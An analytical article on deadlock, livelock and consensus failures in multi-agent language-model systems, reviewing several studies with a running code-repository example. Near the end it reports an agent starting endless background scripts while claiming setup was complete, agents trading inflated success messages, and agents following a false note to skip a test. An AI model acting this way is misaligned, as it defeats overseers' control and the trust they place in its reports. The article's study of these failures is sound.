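- **Hold and wait.** A keeps `parser.py` while it waits for `schema.py`. If A had to request both files together, and got either both or neither, it would never hold a file that B needs while waiting for another.
- **No forced release.** Nobody can take `parser.py` away from A before A has finished. If a supervisor could cancel A's lock, B would get the file and finish its repair.
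- **Circular wait.** A waits for B, and B waits for A. If both had to lock `parser.py` before `schema.py`, B would have had to wait at `parser.py` with empty hands, and A could have locked both files.

Agents can also deadlock when no files are involved. If two agents each wait to read the other's plan before sending their own, neither plan is ever sent.

The second and third conditions are less firm for language-model agents than for ordinary programs. A program holds a lock until it reaches the instruction that releases it, but an agent may decide to release it early. So whether A and B are stuck depends partly on how strictly they follow the rule about keeping locks.

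### Waiting out of politeness

Suppose instead that both files are free. A posts that B should go first, B posts that A should go first, and both wait. The queue stops, as it does in a deadlock, but this standoff is not a circular wait because neither agent holds anything the other needs. Either could start work at once.

A standoff and a true circular wait need different remedies. Cancelling locks or setting a rule about which file to lock first doesn't help in a standoff, because the agents aren't locking any files. A standoff ends as soon as something, such as a coin toss or an orchestrator, picks one agent to start. Picking an agent doesn't resolve a true circular wait, because that agent still can't proceed.

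### Language models at the philosophers' table

The most direct measurements of deadlock use a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain and everyone waits for a neighbour to put one down. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts copies of one language model in all the seats.

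At each step, an agent grabs its left fork, grabs its right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. It sees only its own state and whether the two forks next to it are free. After a meal, it automatically releases both forks and is hungry again. The agents' instructions are to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

In simultaneous mode, all agents choose from the same snapshot of the table, and if two grab the same fork, the agent with the lower number gets it. In sequential mode they move one at a time and see the result of earlier moves. Five models took part, along with agents that chose their actions at random. The results for five seats, without messages, were:

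| Agents | Episodes per mode | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.455 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.437 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random | 30 | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% |

No model had fewer simultaneous deadlocks than the random agents, which deadlocked in 4 of 30 episodes. Gemini deadlocked in 27 of 30, a difference that can't be chance. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%), so its difference from the random agents could easily be chance.

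Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the deadlocks to identical reasoning. In one of their transcripts, three copies of GPT-5.2 each decide to follow a "consistent order" and take the right fork first, and they deadlock immediately. An order prevents deadlock if all the agents rank the forks the same way, but "right first" means each agent starts with a different fork.

Agents that share a strong preference are much more likely to all choose the same side. If five agents each choose left or right by a fair coin toss, the probability that they all choose the same side is $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 6\%$. If each chooses left 98% of the time, the probability that they all choose left is $0.98^5 \approx 90\%$. An agent that acts exactly as its copies do can't break the deadlock by thinking harder. The agents must differ in some way, such as through a random choice or a number that each agent uses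 differently.

### What changed Gemini's rate

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash in simultaneous mode. All rows except the last have five agents.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions, no messages | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| Instructions without any goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.272 |
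| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| An ordering rule | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents | 30 | 10% | 1.111 |

One round of messages hardly helped, while three rounds eliminated deadlock in these 20 episodes. The two conditions also differ in timing, so the result doesn't show that agents need to talk more. With one round, an agent sends its message together with its action, so its neighbours read it one step too late. With three rounds, the agents exchange plans before anyone acts. A single round before the action might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test that.

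Late messages can even make deadlock more frequent. With one round, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%, and its agents did what they had announced in only 29% of cases. Llama's rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3%, while Grok's fell from 70% to 60%. With so few episodes, chance could explain most of these changes.

The ordering rule numbered the agents and required even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This prevents a circular wait, in which every agent holds the fork on the same side while waiting for the other. The advice to predict neighbours is less explicit, but it also reveals much of the solution, since it suggests waiting if everyone is likely to grab a fork at once.

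### What counts as a deadlock

The program declares a deadlock as soon as every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork, and it ends the episode there. Hasan and BusiReddyGari reason that nobody will let go in this position. But releasing a fork is one of the four actions, so the agents could still get out of it on the next step. Random agents usually would. If they choose among the four actions with equal probability, the chance that at least one of five releases its fork on the next step is

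$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%.$$

So none of the random agents' recorded deadlocks would have been permanent. The same may be true of some of the models' deadlocks, but the episodes stop too early to tell. A simple improvement would be to let each episode continue and count a deadlock only if nobody eats for another ten steps.

Timeouts can also count as deadlocks, which mixes circular waits with standoffs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the sequential deadlocks of Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 to a strong tendency to choose "wait" by default, so Claude's 60% deadlock rate in that mode probably consists largely of standoffs. However, they don't seem to have applied the timeout rule as they describe it. Random agents in sequential mode ate only about 1.4 meals in 30 steps, but none of their episodes counts as a deadlock.

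That number of meals is low compared with simultaneous mode, where random agents ate about nine meals per 30 steps. The difference is probably because a step in sequential mode is a move by one agent rather than all five. If so, each agent moves only six times in a sequential episode and 30 times in a simultaneous one, so the sequential agents have far fewer chances to deadlock.

Meals per step can also be misleading, because it divides the meals in an episode by the number of steps the episode lasted. An episode with three meals that deadlocks after six steps scores 0.5, the same as one with fifteen meals in 30 steps. In simultaneous mode, Claude deadlocked in 11 of 20 episodes and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 20, but Claude's agents ate slightly more per step (0.455 and 0.446). They probably ate fewer meals in total, because more of their episodes ended in deadlock. The difference in deadlocks is itself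 uncertain. If the two models were equally prone to deadlock, a gap this large would still turn up about one time in ten.

The fairness score has a similar flaw. Gemini agents with no goal in their instructions ate nothing in any episode, yet received a perfect score for fairness.

### Why ten agents did better

It's odd that ten Gemini agents deadlocked in 10% of episodes and five in 90%, since bigger groups are usually harder to coordinate. The measure explains at least part of this. A recorded deadlock requires every fork on the table to be in someone's hand, so ten agents have to line up instead of five. If five agents line up at a given step with probability $x$, ten agents that behave in the same way do so with probability of roughly $x^2$. A rate of 90% over 30 steps corresponds to

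$$x = 1 - 0.1^{1/30} \approx 7.4\%,$$

which gives $x^2 \approx 0.55\%$ per step for ten agents, or about 15% per episode. The observed 10% is close to that. Random play also went from 13.3% to no deadlocks at all. By this calculation, the larger group didn't coordinate any better.

The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk. If most deadlocks occurred on the first move, 90% for five agents would imply about 81% for ten, which is far too high. Gemini's low meal rate with five agents suggests that many episodes ended before anyone ate, so group size may not be the whole explanation. Knowing at which step each deadlock occurred would settle the question.

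The measure has the opposite problem with three agents, where random play deadlocked about 60% of the time. GPT-5.2's 95% deadlock rate with three agents, which was prominent in the first edition, is therefore less striking than it looks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari dropped the three-agent condition from their revised edition in June 2026.

### Protocol or capability?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that whether a group deadlocks depends on its protocol (when each agent acts, what it knows and which rules it follows) rather than on its members' capability. They don't think the models' reasoning is at fault, because the models understand the problem and can describe ways to avoid deadlock.

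Gemini went from 90% to 0% when it got a rule of a few lines, which is good evidence that the protocol matters a great deal. Deadlock rates in sequential mode also don't seem to follow the models' ability, since Llama 4 Maverick never deadlocked there and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did.

But this evidence doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. The tests of longer discussion and different instructions used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. And under one fixed protocol, the five models ranged from 25% to 90%, so the model matters too, though the difference could come from a habit, such as a preference for grabbing early, rather than ability. A more capable model might also work out the ordering rule for itself, which would make the protocol matter less.

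*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) tested models on a different task. A model had to write a program that delegated parts of small games, such as a sealed-bid auction, to other copies of itself running at the same time. GPT-5.4 managed this in 9 of 24 trials, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 22 of 24 on the same tasks. These are counts of valid runs, and the failures may not have been deadlocks. Still, they show that a better model can make a large difference under an unchanged protocol. All five models in the fork experiments now have successors, which might do better or might just make the same move more consistently.

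### Lock orders and timeouts

The oldest remedy attacks the circular wait. Give every file a rank $r$, and let an agent request a file only if it ranks above every file the agent already holds. Suppose that agents $a_1, \dots, a_k$ nevertheless formed a circle, with $a_i$ waiting for file $f_i$, which $a_{i+1}$ holds. Since $a_{i+1}$ holds $f_i$ and has requested $f_{i+1}$, the second file must rank higher. Going around the circle gives

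$$r(f_1) < r(f_2) < \dots < r(f_k) < r(f_1),$$

which is impossible.

With alphabetical order, B may not request `parser.py` while holding `schema.py`. It has to release `schema.py` and then lock both files in order. That is inconvenient for agents that repair code, because they often discover halfway through which other files they need. The order also guarantees that there is no deadlock only if every agent follows it. Gemini's agents followed their rule because it was in their instructions, but another model might not. If the locking software refuses out-of-order requests, the guarantee no longer depends on agents following instructions.

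A lock order doesn't guarantee that every agent gets a turn, and computer scientists call it **starvation** when one never does. With the ordering rule, Gemini's agents had no deadlocks and ate 0.733 meals per step, or 22 meals in every episode, which was the best result for five agents. Their fairness score was 0.409, the lowest of any condition Gemini played. If the agents follow the rule exactly and contested forks go to the lower-numbered agent, agent 2 eats ten times, agents 0 and 4 eat six times each, and agents 1 and 3 never eat. These counts reproduce both published scores.

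Timeouts remove the third condition. If A can keep `parser.py` for at most ten minutes, B waits no longer than that for A to release it. Unlike a lock order, a timeout also helps when an agent forgets to release a lock, as Cursor's agents did. But ten minutes may be too short for a slow repair, and then B starts editing a file that A has half changed. If A doesn't notice that its lock has expired, both edit the file at once, which the lock was supposed to prevent. Two agents with the same timeout may also give up together, retry together and block each other again. To avoid this livelock, programmers usually add a random delay before each new attempt.

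### Detecting a deadlock and replanning

A third approach lets deadlocks happen and then looks for them. The program draws an arrow from each agent to the agent it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, the agents in it are deadlocked. In the repository, the arrows would run from A to B and from B back to A.

In *SyncPlan*, You, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built this into a system for coordinating characters in video games. In a single call, a language model writes a list of actions for each character. The lists can include steps that wait for another character to reach a certain point in its list, or for something in the game to reach a certain state, such as an enemy becoming visible. An ordinary program then carries out the lists, checks for loops at every frame, and calls the model for a new plan if it finds a loop. A separate small neural network also requests a new plan when events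 have made the old one obsolete.

In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, SyncPlan succeeded in 96.1% of episodes under normal rules. The best earlier system based on language models, DPT-Agent, reached 91.3%. In three versions where dropped items and other mishaps disrupted play, the margin over the best such system ranged from 3.7 to 21.5 percentage points. (You and colleagues give an average advantage of 12.2 points over the strongest competitor in each setting. That figure fits a comparison with DPT-Agent throughout, and against the best competitor each time the average is 10.6.)

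It is hard to tell from these results how much the deadlock detector itself helps. The system also differs from its competitors in how it plans, and You and colleagues trained its model with penalties for deadlocks. In Honor of Kings, a game with teams of five, an untrained version using Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 72.1%, only slightly ahead of DPT-Agent's 68.7%. The trained version scored 86.3%. In the main comparisons, You and colleagues switch off the network that spots obsolete plans, but they never switch off the search for loops alone.

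The search is guaranteed to detect a loop of agents waiting for agents, but the next plan may still contain one. The search also misses some deadlocks because it ignores waits for things in the game. Suppose one cook is waiting for the pot to be full, but only the second cook can fill it, and the second is waiting for the first to finish. The only arrow runs from the second cook to the first, so the program finds no loop. You et al. leave "persistent stalls" to future work.

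### Workflows that cannot deadlock

The most thorough remedy is to write the coordination so that deadlock cannot arise. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) do this for messages in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*. A message sequence chart shows each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. The developer writes one global workflow in a language based on these charts, and software derives a separate local program for each agent. Since every message appears once in the global workflow, each sending step has a matching receiving step.

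Choices are the difficult part, because an agent may not know what another agent has chosen. In one of their examples, a planner decides whether its plan needs a review. If it does, a reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator while an executor carries out the plan and sends the orchestrator its result. The workflow requires the orchestrator to read the critique first. If the orchestrator takes whatever message arrives first, it may read the result too early, and the run can't be completed as specified. The software therefore adds a message in which the planner tells the orchestrator whether to expect a critique. In general, an agent that makes a choice announces it to every agent whose later steps it may affect.

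Bollig and colleagues define freedom from deadlock as follows. Let $[\![D]\!]$ be the set of complete executions of a group of local programs $D$, and $[\![D]\!]_{\text{pref}}$ the set of partial ones. Then $D$ is deadlock-free if

$$\forall M \in [\![D]\!]_{\text{pref}}\;\; \exists M' \in [\![D]\!]:\; M \preceq M',$$

where $M \preceq M'$ means that $M'$ continues $M$. In words, wherever the group has got to, there is still a way to finish. They proved that programs derived in this way satisfy the definition, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result also covers workflows that a language model writes during a run, provided they obey the rules of the language. The model then doesn't have to get the matching of messages right by itself.

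A group that always has a way to finish can still run forever without deadlocking, because one agent decides when a loop ends and may never end it. The proof also treats each model call, tool call or human decision as a step that returns a value of the right type, and doesn't cover what happens inside it. If A and B lock files inside such steps, they can block each other as before. To prevent this, the repository's workflow would have to represent the locks as messages, or the locking software would need its own order for taking locks.

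Bollig and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee correct outputs from the models or success at the task. Lock orders, timeouts and loop detection don't guarantee these either, because all four methods deal with waiting and don't examine what the agents write.

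## Livelock: agents that stay busy and never finish

Agents A, B and C in the repository can livelock by repeatedly undoing each other's changes to one function. Lock orders and loop detection don't help, because every agent gets the lock when it requests it. Detecting this livelock requires checking whether the task is progressing rather than checking the locks.

### A measure of progress

Whether a task advances depends on what counts as progress. Let $m(\sigma)$ be a number that measures how much of the task is complete in state $\sigma$, and let $M_t$ be the best value the group has reached after $t$ actions:

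$$M_t = \max_{s \le t} m(\sigma_s).$$

The group is in livelock from time $t_0$ on if its agents never stop acting and

$$M_t = M_{t_0} < m_{\text{goal}} \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

In the repository, $m$ could be how many of the original forty tests pass. The definition uses the best value so far because the current value can go up and down. If C's rewrite breaks another test and A's next edit repairs it, the repair raises the count by one, but the group is back where it was before the rewrite.

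A badly chosen measure of progress can rise when the group is little or no closer to finishing. The number of tasks marked as done rises when agent E corrects a comment and closes the task, and the share of tests that pass rises when somebody deletes a failing test. Even a good measure can stay flat during useful work, for example if agent B spends three hours tracing a bug and no new test passes until the end.

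In a deadlock, $M_t$ is flat too, but the agents can't act. The two can look alike in a log, because an agent that checks a lock every minute keeps adding entries while it is stuck, so it is better to count only actions that could change the shared work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on robots that transport goods, also separates livelock from oscillation, in which a pattern recurs. Robots in livelock can keep dodging each other without ever returning to an earlier position. The oscillating answers that Pitre and colleagues counted in debates are therefore only one form of a lack of progress.

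### Why every detector needs a deadline

A finite log usually can't prove that a group of agents is in livelock. If a deterministic program returns to exactly the same state, it will repeat the same steps forever, so one repeated state proves that it will never finish. This test rarely works for language-model agents, because they normally choose their words with some randomness and their contexts grow as they act.

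What remains is a rule such as "raise an alarm if $M_t$ hasn't risen in the last $k$ rounds". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three simpler rules that developers can use:

- stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 50;
- stop if the agent makes the same tool call with the same arguments $k$ times;
- raise an alarm if the agent's state hasn't changed in $k$ steps.

The first rule would eventually stop A, B and C, but it would also stop a healthy group with a long task. The second could miss them if they word each edit a little differently. The third would miss them too, because the function changes with every edit. The guide's formula for the second rule is stricter than its description, since it reports a loop as soon as two identical calls occur within a certain number of steps. An agent that runs the tests before and after an edit, as it should, would be reported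 as looping.

Rules about repeated calls suit a single agent better. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, counted a livelock whenever an agent made three identical tool calls in a row. One agent had to calculate an average profit from a file. It got the right answer within a few turns, then kept recalculating it until it reached the ten-turn limit. Seven older models met the criterion in 1 of 7 runs of this harmless task, 3 of 7 runs of a malicious request and 5 of 14 runs of two ethical dilemmas. Each model ran each task only once, so these counts are more useful as examples than as rates. A single agent can also repeat calls like this on its own, whereas A, B and C would each finish if the other two left.

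Slow convergence is harder to tell apart from livelock because both can look flat over a few rounds. Suppose two agents start 50 apart on some number and their disagreement shrinks by 5% each round. They need about 76 rounds to get within 1 of each other, so a 50-round limit would record a failure even though they were making steady progress. Measuring the size of the disagreement, as well as whether it has ended, helps distinguish the two. If the ratio of each round's disagreement to the previous round's stays below 1, that indicates convergence, while a ratio that hovers around 1 suggests livelock.

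### Choosing k

A small $k$ interrupts healthy groups, while a large one wastes tokens. Suppose each of the five agents takes one turn per round, a round uses 100,000 tokens, and a healthy group repairs one test per round with probability $p$ and otherwise none. For each test, the chance that the group goes $k$ rounds without a repair and sets off a false alarm is $(1-p)^k$.

| $k$ | At least one false alarm in forty easy repairs ($p = 0.5$) | False alarm in one hard repair ($p = 0.1$) | Tokens spent before the alarm in a real livelock |
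|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 99% | 73% | 300,000 |
| 5 | 72% | 59% | 500,000 |
| 10 | 4% | 35% | 1 million |
| 20 | under 0.01% | 12% | 2 million |
| 40 | practically 0% | 1.5% | 4 million |

Ten rounds would be a reasonable choice if all the repairs were easy, but the last few tests in a queue are often the hard ones. The right choice also depends on what the alarm does. Let $q$ be the chance that the group is in livelock on a given repair, and let a false alarm cost as much as $F$ rounds. The expected loss, in rounds, is

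$$L(k) = q\,k + (1-q)\,(1-p)^k F.$$

With $p = q = 0.1$, the best $k$ is 28 if the alarm ends the run and throws away 20 rounds of work. If the alarm only makes an orchestrator read the log, which takes two rounds, the best $k$ is 6. So it makes sense to have two thresholds, one for a quick check and a much later one for stopping the run.

Many developers use only a fixed limit on turns, and some don't set even that. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches agents' source code for loops without an effective limit. It reported 74 such loops in 6,549 repositories, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the code keeps calling the model as long as its output requests another web search. The code adds every exchange to the message history, so the calls also get more expensive.

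The common frameworks offer limits, but developers leave them out, set them badly or put them where they don't cover the whole loop. The last mistake is easy to make with several agents. If each agent may take 50 turns and then hand the task to another agent whose count starts at zero, two agents can pass it back and forth forever. The figure of 47 projects is a poor guide to how often loops happen in practice, because the program may miss some, and a loop without a limit may still end every time. Hou and colleagues also exclude loops whose lack of progress isn't visible in the code, which rules out cases like A, B and C.

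### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, measured how often groups stall on the very simple task of agreeing on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each group has 4, 8 or 16 agents, and each agent starts with a random number. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, reads the others' proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a result. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

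No agent gains anything from one number over another. If all agents first proposed their own numbers and then adopted the lowest, they would agree in the second round. Yet most groups failed, even though none of these had a faulty member:

| Groups without faulty agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Four agents | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents | 33.3% |
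| Qwen3-14B, prompt without a warning | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that malicious agents may be present | 59.1% |

Most of the failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number, so Berdoz and colleagues describe them as a loss of liveness. A timeout can mean either that the numbers never converged or that they converged but too few agents voted to stop. In the second case, the agents have agreed but don't recognise that the task is finished, much like the agent that kept recalculating the average profit.

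The difference between the two models is too large to be chance. The effect of group size is less certain. Berdoz and colleagues report 25 runs for each of twelve combinations of model, group size and prompt, which makes 300, but they also report a total of 600. If 300 is right, each group size had 100 runs, and a drop from 46.6% to 33.3% would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

Berdoz and colleagues compare a prompt that warns about malicious agents with one that, as printed in their appendix, tells the agents that there are none and adds "trust them!". They describe the second prompt as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, and conclude that merely mentioning them does harm. But some of the 16 points may come from the reassurance, and a prompt that didn't raise the subject might give a result anywhere in between.

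### Eight votes out of eight

In a second experiment, eight honest Qwen3-14B agents played with one to four Byzantine agents, a term from fault-tolerant computing for members that may send arbitrary or misleading messages. The Byzantine agents had secret instructions to keep the honest agents from agreeing, but had to send everyone the same message in each round. Even one sharply reduced the rate of agreement, though they rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number.

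The stopping rule probably contributed. It requires at least two thirds of all agents to vote to stop in the same round, and that total includes the Byzantine agents, whose instructions describe voting to continue as "usually best". With eight honest agents and four Byzantine ones, the threshold is eight votes, so if the Byzantine agents vote to continue, every honest agent has to vote to stop. The same is true with three Byzantine agents, because two thirds of eleven rounds up to eight.

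One honest agent that never votes to stop can hold up the group until the limit. Occasional hesitation matters much less. If the honest agents had agreed and each voted to stop with a probability of 0.9, all eight would do so in 43% of rounds, and the game would soon end. The instructions could easily produce an agent that never votes to stop, because they state that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which can't happen while a Byzantine agent is proposing something else. A separate instruction for the vote says that malicious agents may never agree and that this is okay, so an honest agent's vote may depend on which instruction it follows. The experiment would be more informative if it recorded how often all the honest agents held the same number when the game reached the limit.

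Both models were small by the standards of 2026 and came from one family, and newer results suggest that this matters a lot. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), seven models played a different agreement game on a network. The open models agreed only when messages reached the whole group or when there was an initial majority. GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement with messages to its neighbours only, by including more information about what other neighbours were doing. It even reached agreement without any messages, by following the majority. Groups typically either agreed by round 30 or stayed stuck, so in that game a limit far above 30 rounds would mostly waste tokens.

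*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) reports agreement after 9 rounds for GPT-5.4-Mini agents, 11 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had instructions to compromise in every round, but in some rounds their disagreement grew. In one condition with higher token costs, the Claude group overran its budget in the final round, so a group can fail for lack of tokens while it is still converging. Neither study repeats Berdoz and colleagues' game, so 41.6% shouldn't be taken as the failure or success rate of current models. But the comparison suggests that a better model can remove much of the problem without a new protocol.

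### Trimming the extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, responded to these results with a method from classical computing. When every agent can communicate with every other, an algorithm that guarantees agreement among $N$ agents with $B$ Byzantine members exists if and only if

$$N \ge 3B + 1.$$

Eight honest and four Byzantine agents make 12, one fewer than the 13 the bound requires. The bound allows Byzantine agents to send different messages to different members. Berdoz and colleagues forbade this, so their task is easier than the one the bound assumes. The theorem shows only that a suitable algorithm exists, and agents that follow a prompt may not run that algorithm.

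Anand and Pappas tested fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, with varying numbers of Byzantine agents. The agents again had to agree on a number between 0 and 50, but they saw only the previous round's proposals and could not vote to stop the game, which ran for a fixed number of rounds. The Byzantine agents had instructions to pull the others apart, some toward high numbers and some toward low ones.

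The remedy is a filter program that sorts the proposals and removes the $B$ lowest and the $B$ highest before an honest agent sees them. The table gives the share of ten trials that ended in agreement at each of three temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.

| Temperature | No faulty agents | Two faulty | Two faulty, filtered | Four faulty | Four faulty, filtered |
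|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

All of these groups are within the bound, which allows up to seven faulty agents alongside fifteen honest ones. With six faulty agents and no filter, no group agreed, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The individual percentages are very noisy, but the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is too consistent to be due to chance.

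It is less clear that the filter works by removing bad proposals. Anand and Pappas also tested it with no faulty agents, removing the six highest and six lowest values, and agreement rose from 60% to 100%. With fifteen proposals, this leaves only the middle three, so every agent sees roughly the same few numbers and has little to decide. A program that took the middle value would bring everyone to the same number in one round, without a language model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed rule can make agents agree, but much weaker evidence that it improves the agents' own coordination.

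The experiment had no vote, so it also doesn't test whether a filter would have prevented the timeouts in Berdoz and colleagues' game. A filter might help, because once eight honest agents hold the same number, removing the four lowest and four highest of the twelve proposals always leaves four copies of that number, whatever the Byzantine agents propose. An honest agent that saw only those four would have no reason to doubt that the group had agreed.

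The filter has two limits. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer adversary could propose values inside the honest agents' range, which the filter wouldn't remove. The filter also works only on proposals that a program can sort. A, B and C disagree about what a function should return when it gets no input, and there is no middle value between an error message and an empty result. Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans and answers to future work.

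### When an answer is stable enough to stop

A group can also stop too early. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13 in one round. After they read each other's reasoning, one corrects its mistake, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A rule that stops at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer, 17.

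The Aegean system stops when at least $\alpha$ agents give the same answer and continue to support it for $\beta$ rounds in a row. If the majority changes, the count starts again. On a set of school mathematics problems, with three agents and $\alpha = 2$, accuracy was 85% at $\beta = 1$ and about 98% at $\beta = 2$. Raising $\beta$ to 3 or 4 did not improve accuracy further, and the average time per problem rose from 4.8 seconds at $\beta = 1$ to 9.7 seconds at $\beta = 4$. Most wrong majorities evidently broke up within one round, and the rest lasted through the next two as well.

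The size of the required majority mattered in a similar way. When five agents worked on olympiad problems, accepting the first answer gave almost no correct results. Requiring three matching answers raised accuracy to about 43%, and requiring four or five took longer without improving accuracy further.

Stopping when agents agree can save many tokens compared with running a fixed number of rounds, because problems differ in difficulty. Groups took an average of 2.0 rounds to agree on the school problems and 4.1 on harder competition problems. Compared with a system with fixed limits, Aegean used 4.4 times fewer tokens on the school problems but only 1.1 times fewer on the olympiad problems, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 points lower. Part of Aegean's gain in speed comes from not waiting for the slowest agent once enough others agree. On the competition problems, the slowest model took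 371 seconds per round and the fastest took about 6.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that Aegean eventually returns an answer and that its answers never get worse. The second proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Their own test contradicts this. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54% on competition problems after reading the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, which got 70% right, but it would have reached 70% if the assumption held. Agents that adopt a wrong majority answer violate the assumption more directly.

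The proof that Aegean always finishes covers only the basic protocol, in which the leader may return an answer after two rounds of revision, and not the extra conditions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the majority keeps switching between 13 and 17, the stability count never reaches 2, so the stability rule never applies. In the experiments, a limit of five rounds stopped such groups. The repository would therefore need a rule for recognising livelock as well as one for recognising agreement. The agreement rule would accept a repair once all the tests pass, and the livelock rule would trigger intervention when the number of passing tests has stayed flat for too long.

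### Two loops outside the laboratory games

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest documented conversation between looping agents. The researchers gave agents email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. A researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

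The agents used only 60,000 tokens over the nine days, or about 6,700 a day. The total is less than a single round uses in the repository example. It is also doubtful that this was a livelock, because the agents were told to keep asking questions and had no goal against which to measure progress. The case shows that agents may not question an instruction that has no end point, which is a different weakness from failing to finish a task that has one.

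The researchers got the idea from a false alarm. Ash and Flux had earlier seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to continue. Checking who was writing, and not only how much, could have prevented the shutdown.

Three other attempts to cause a loop had mixed results. When a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it waited about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. When the check itself changed the file, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. The scripts ran without further calls to the model, so a limit on the agent's turns wouldn't have stopped them. In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but corrected the mistake after about six minutes.

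The second loop comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. In the project's second phase, Claudius reported to a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". One of Cash's messages mentions 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this seems to be how long the agents had been building up their sales and may not be the length of the conversation. Anthropic doesn't say how much these conversations cost.

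This is closer to a livelock, because the agents had a business to run. The published messages also show why an agent's own reports are a poor measure of progress. Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement", and Claudius answered with an "ultimate final confirmation". Each message claimed more success than the last, and even the supposedly final ones received replies. Sales or completed orders would have been better measures, because the agents couldn't increase them by congratulating each other. Anthropic eventually solved the problem with more forceful instructions, but doesn't say what they were or how often the conversations had happened before.

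## How one false claim spreads through a group

A group can avoid every stall and still base its finished work on a false claim. This happened in the repository, where D's false note about the time-zone test spread to the other agents.

### Adoption, coverage and false consensus

To measure this spread, we need to define when an agent has taken over a claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent **adopts** a false claim if the claim becomes a premise of its output. The agent may state the claim or something that implies it, or it may never mention the claim but draw a conclusion or take an action that would make no sense without it. C adopts D's note by skipping the test. An agent that writes "D thinks the test is faulty, but the log shows a real bug" mentions the claim without adopting it.

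Counting agents as having adopted a false claim when they mention it only to reject it can change results a lot. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted false facts and other unwanted content in agents' instructions and tools, then counted adoptions both by searching the answers for keywords from that content and by asking a language model to judge the answers. The keyword search counted answers such as "The capital is NOT Lyon, it's Paris" as adoptions. On false facts, its false-positive rate was 83% measured against the language model's judgments.

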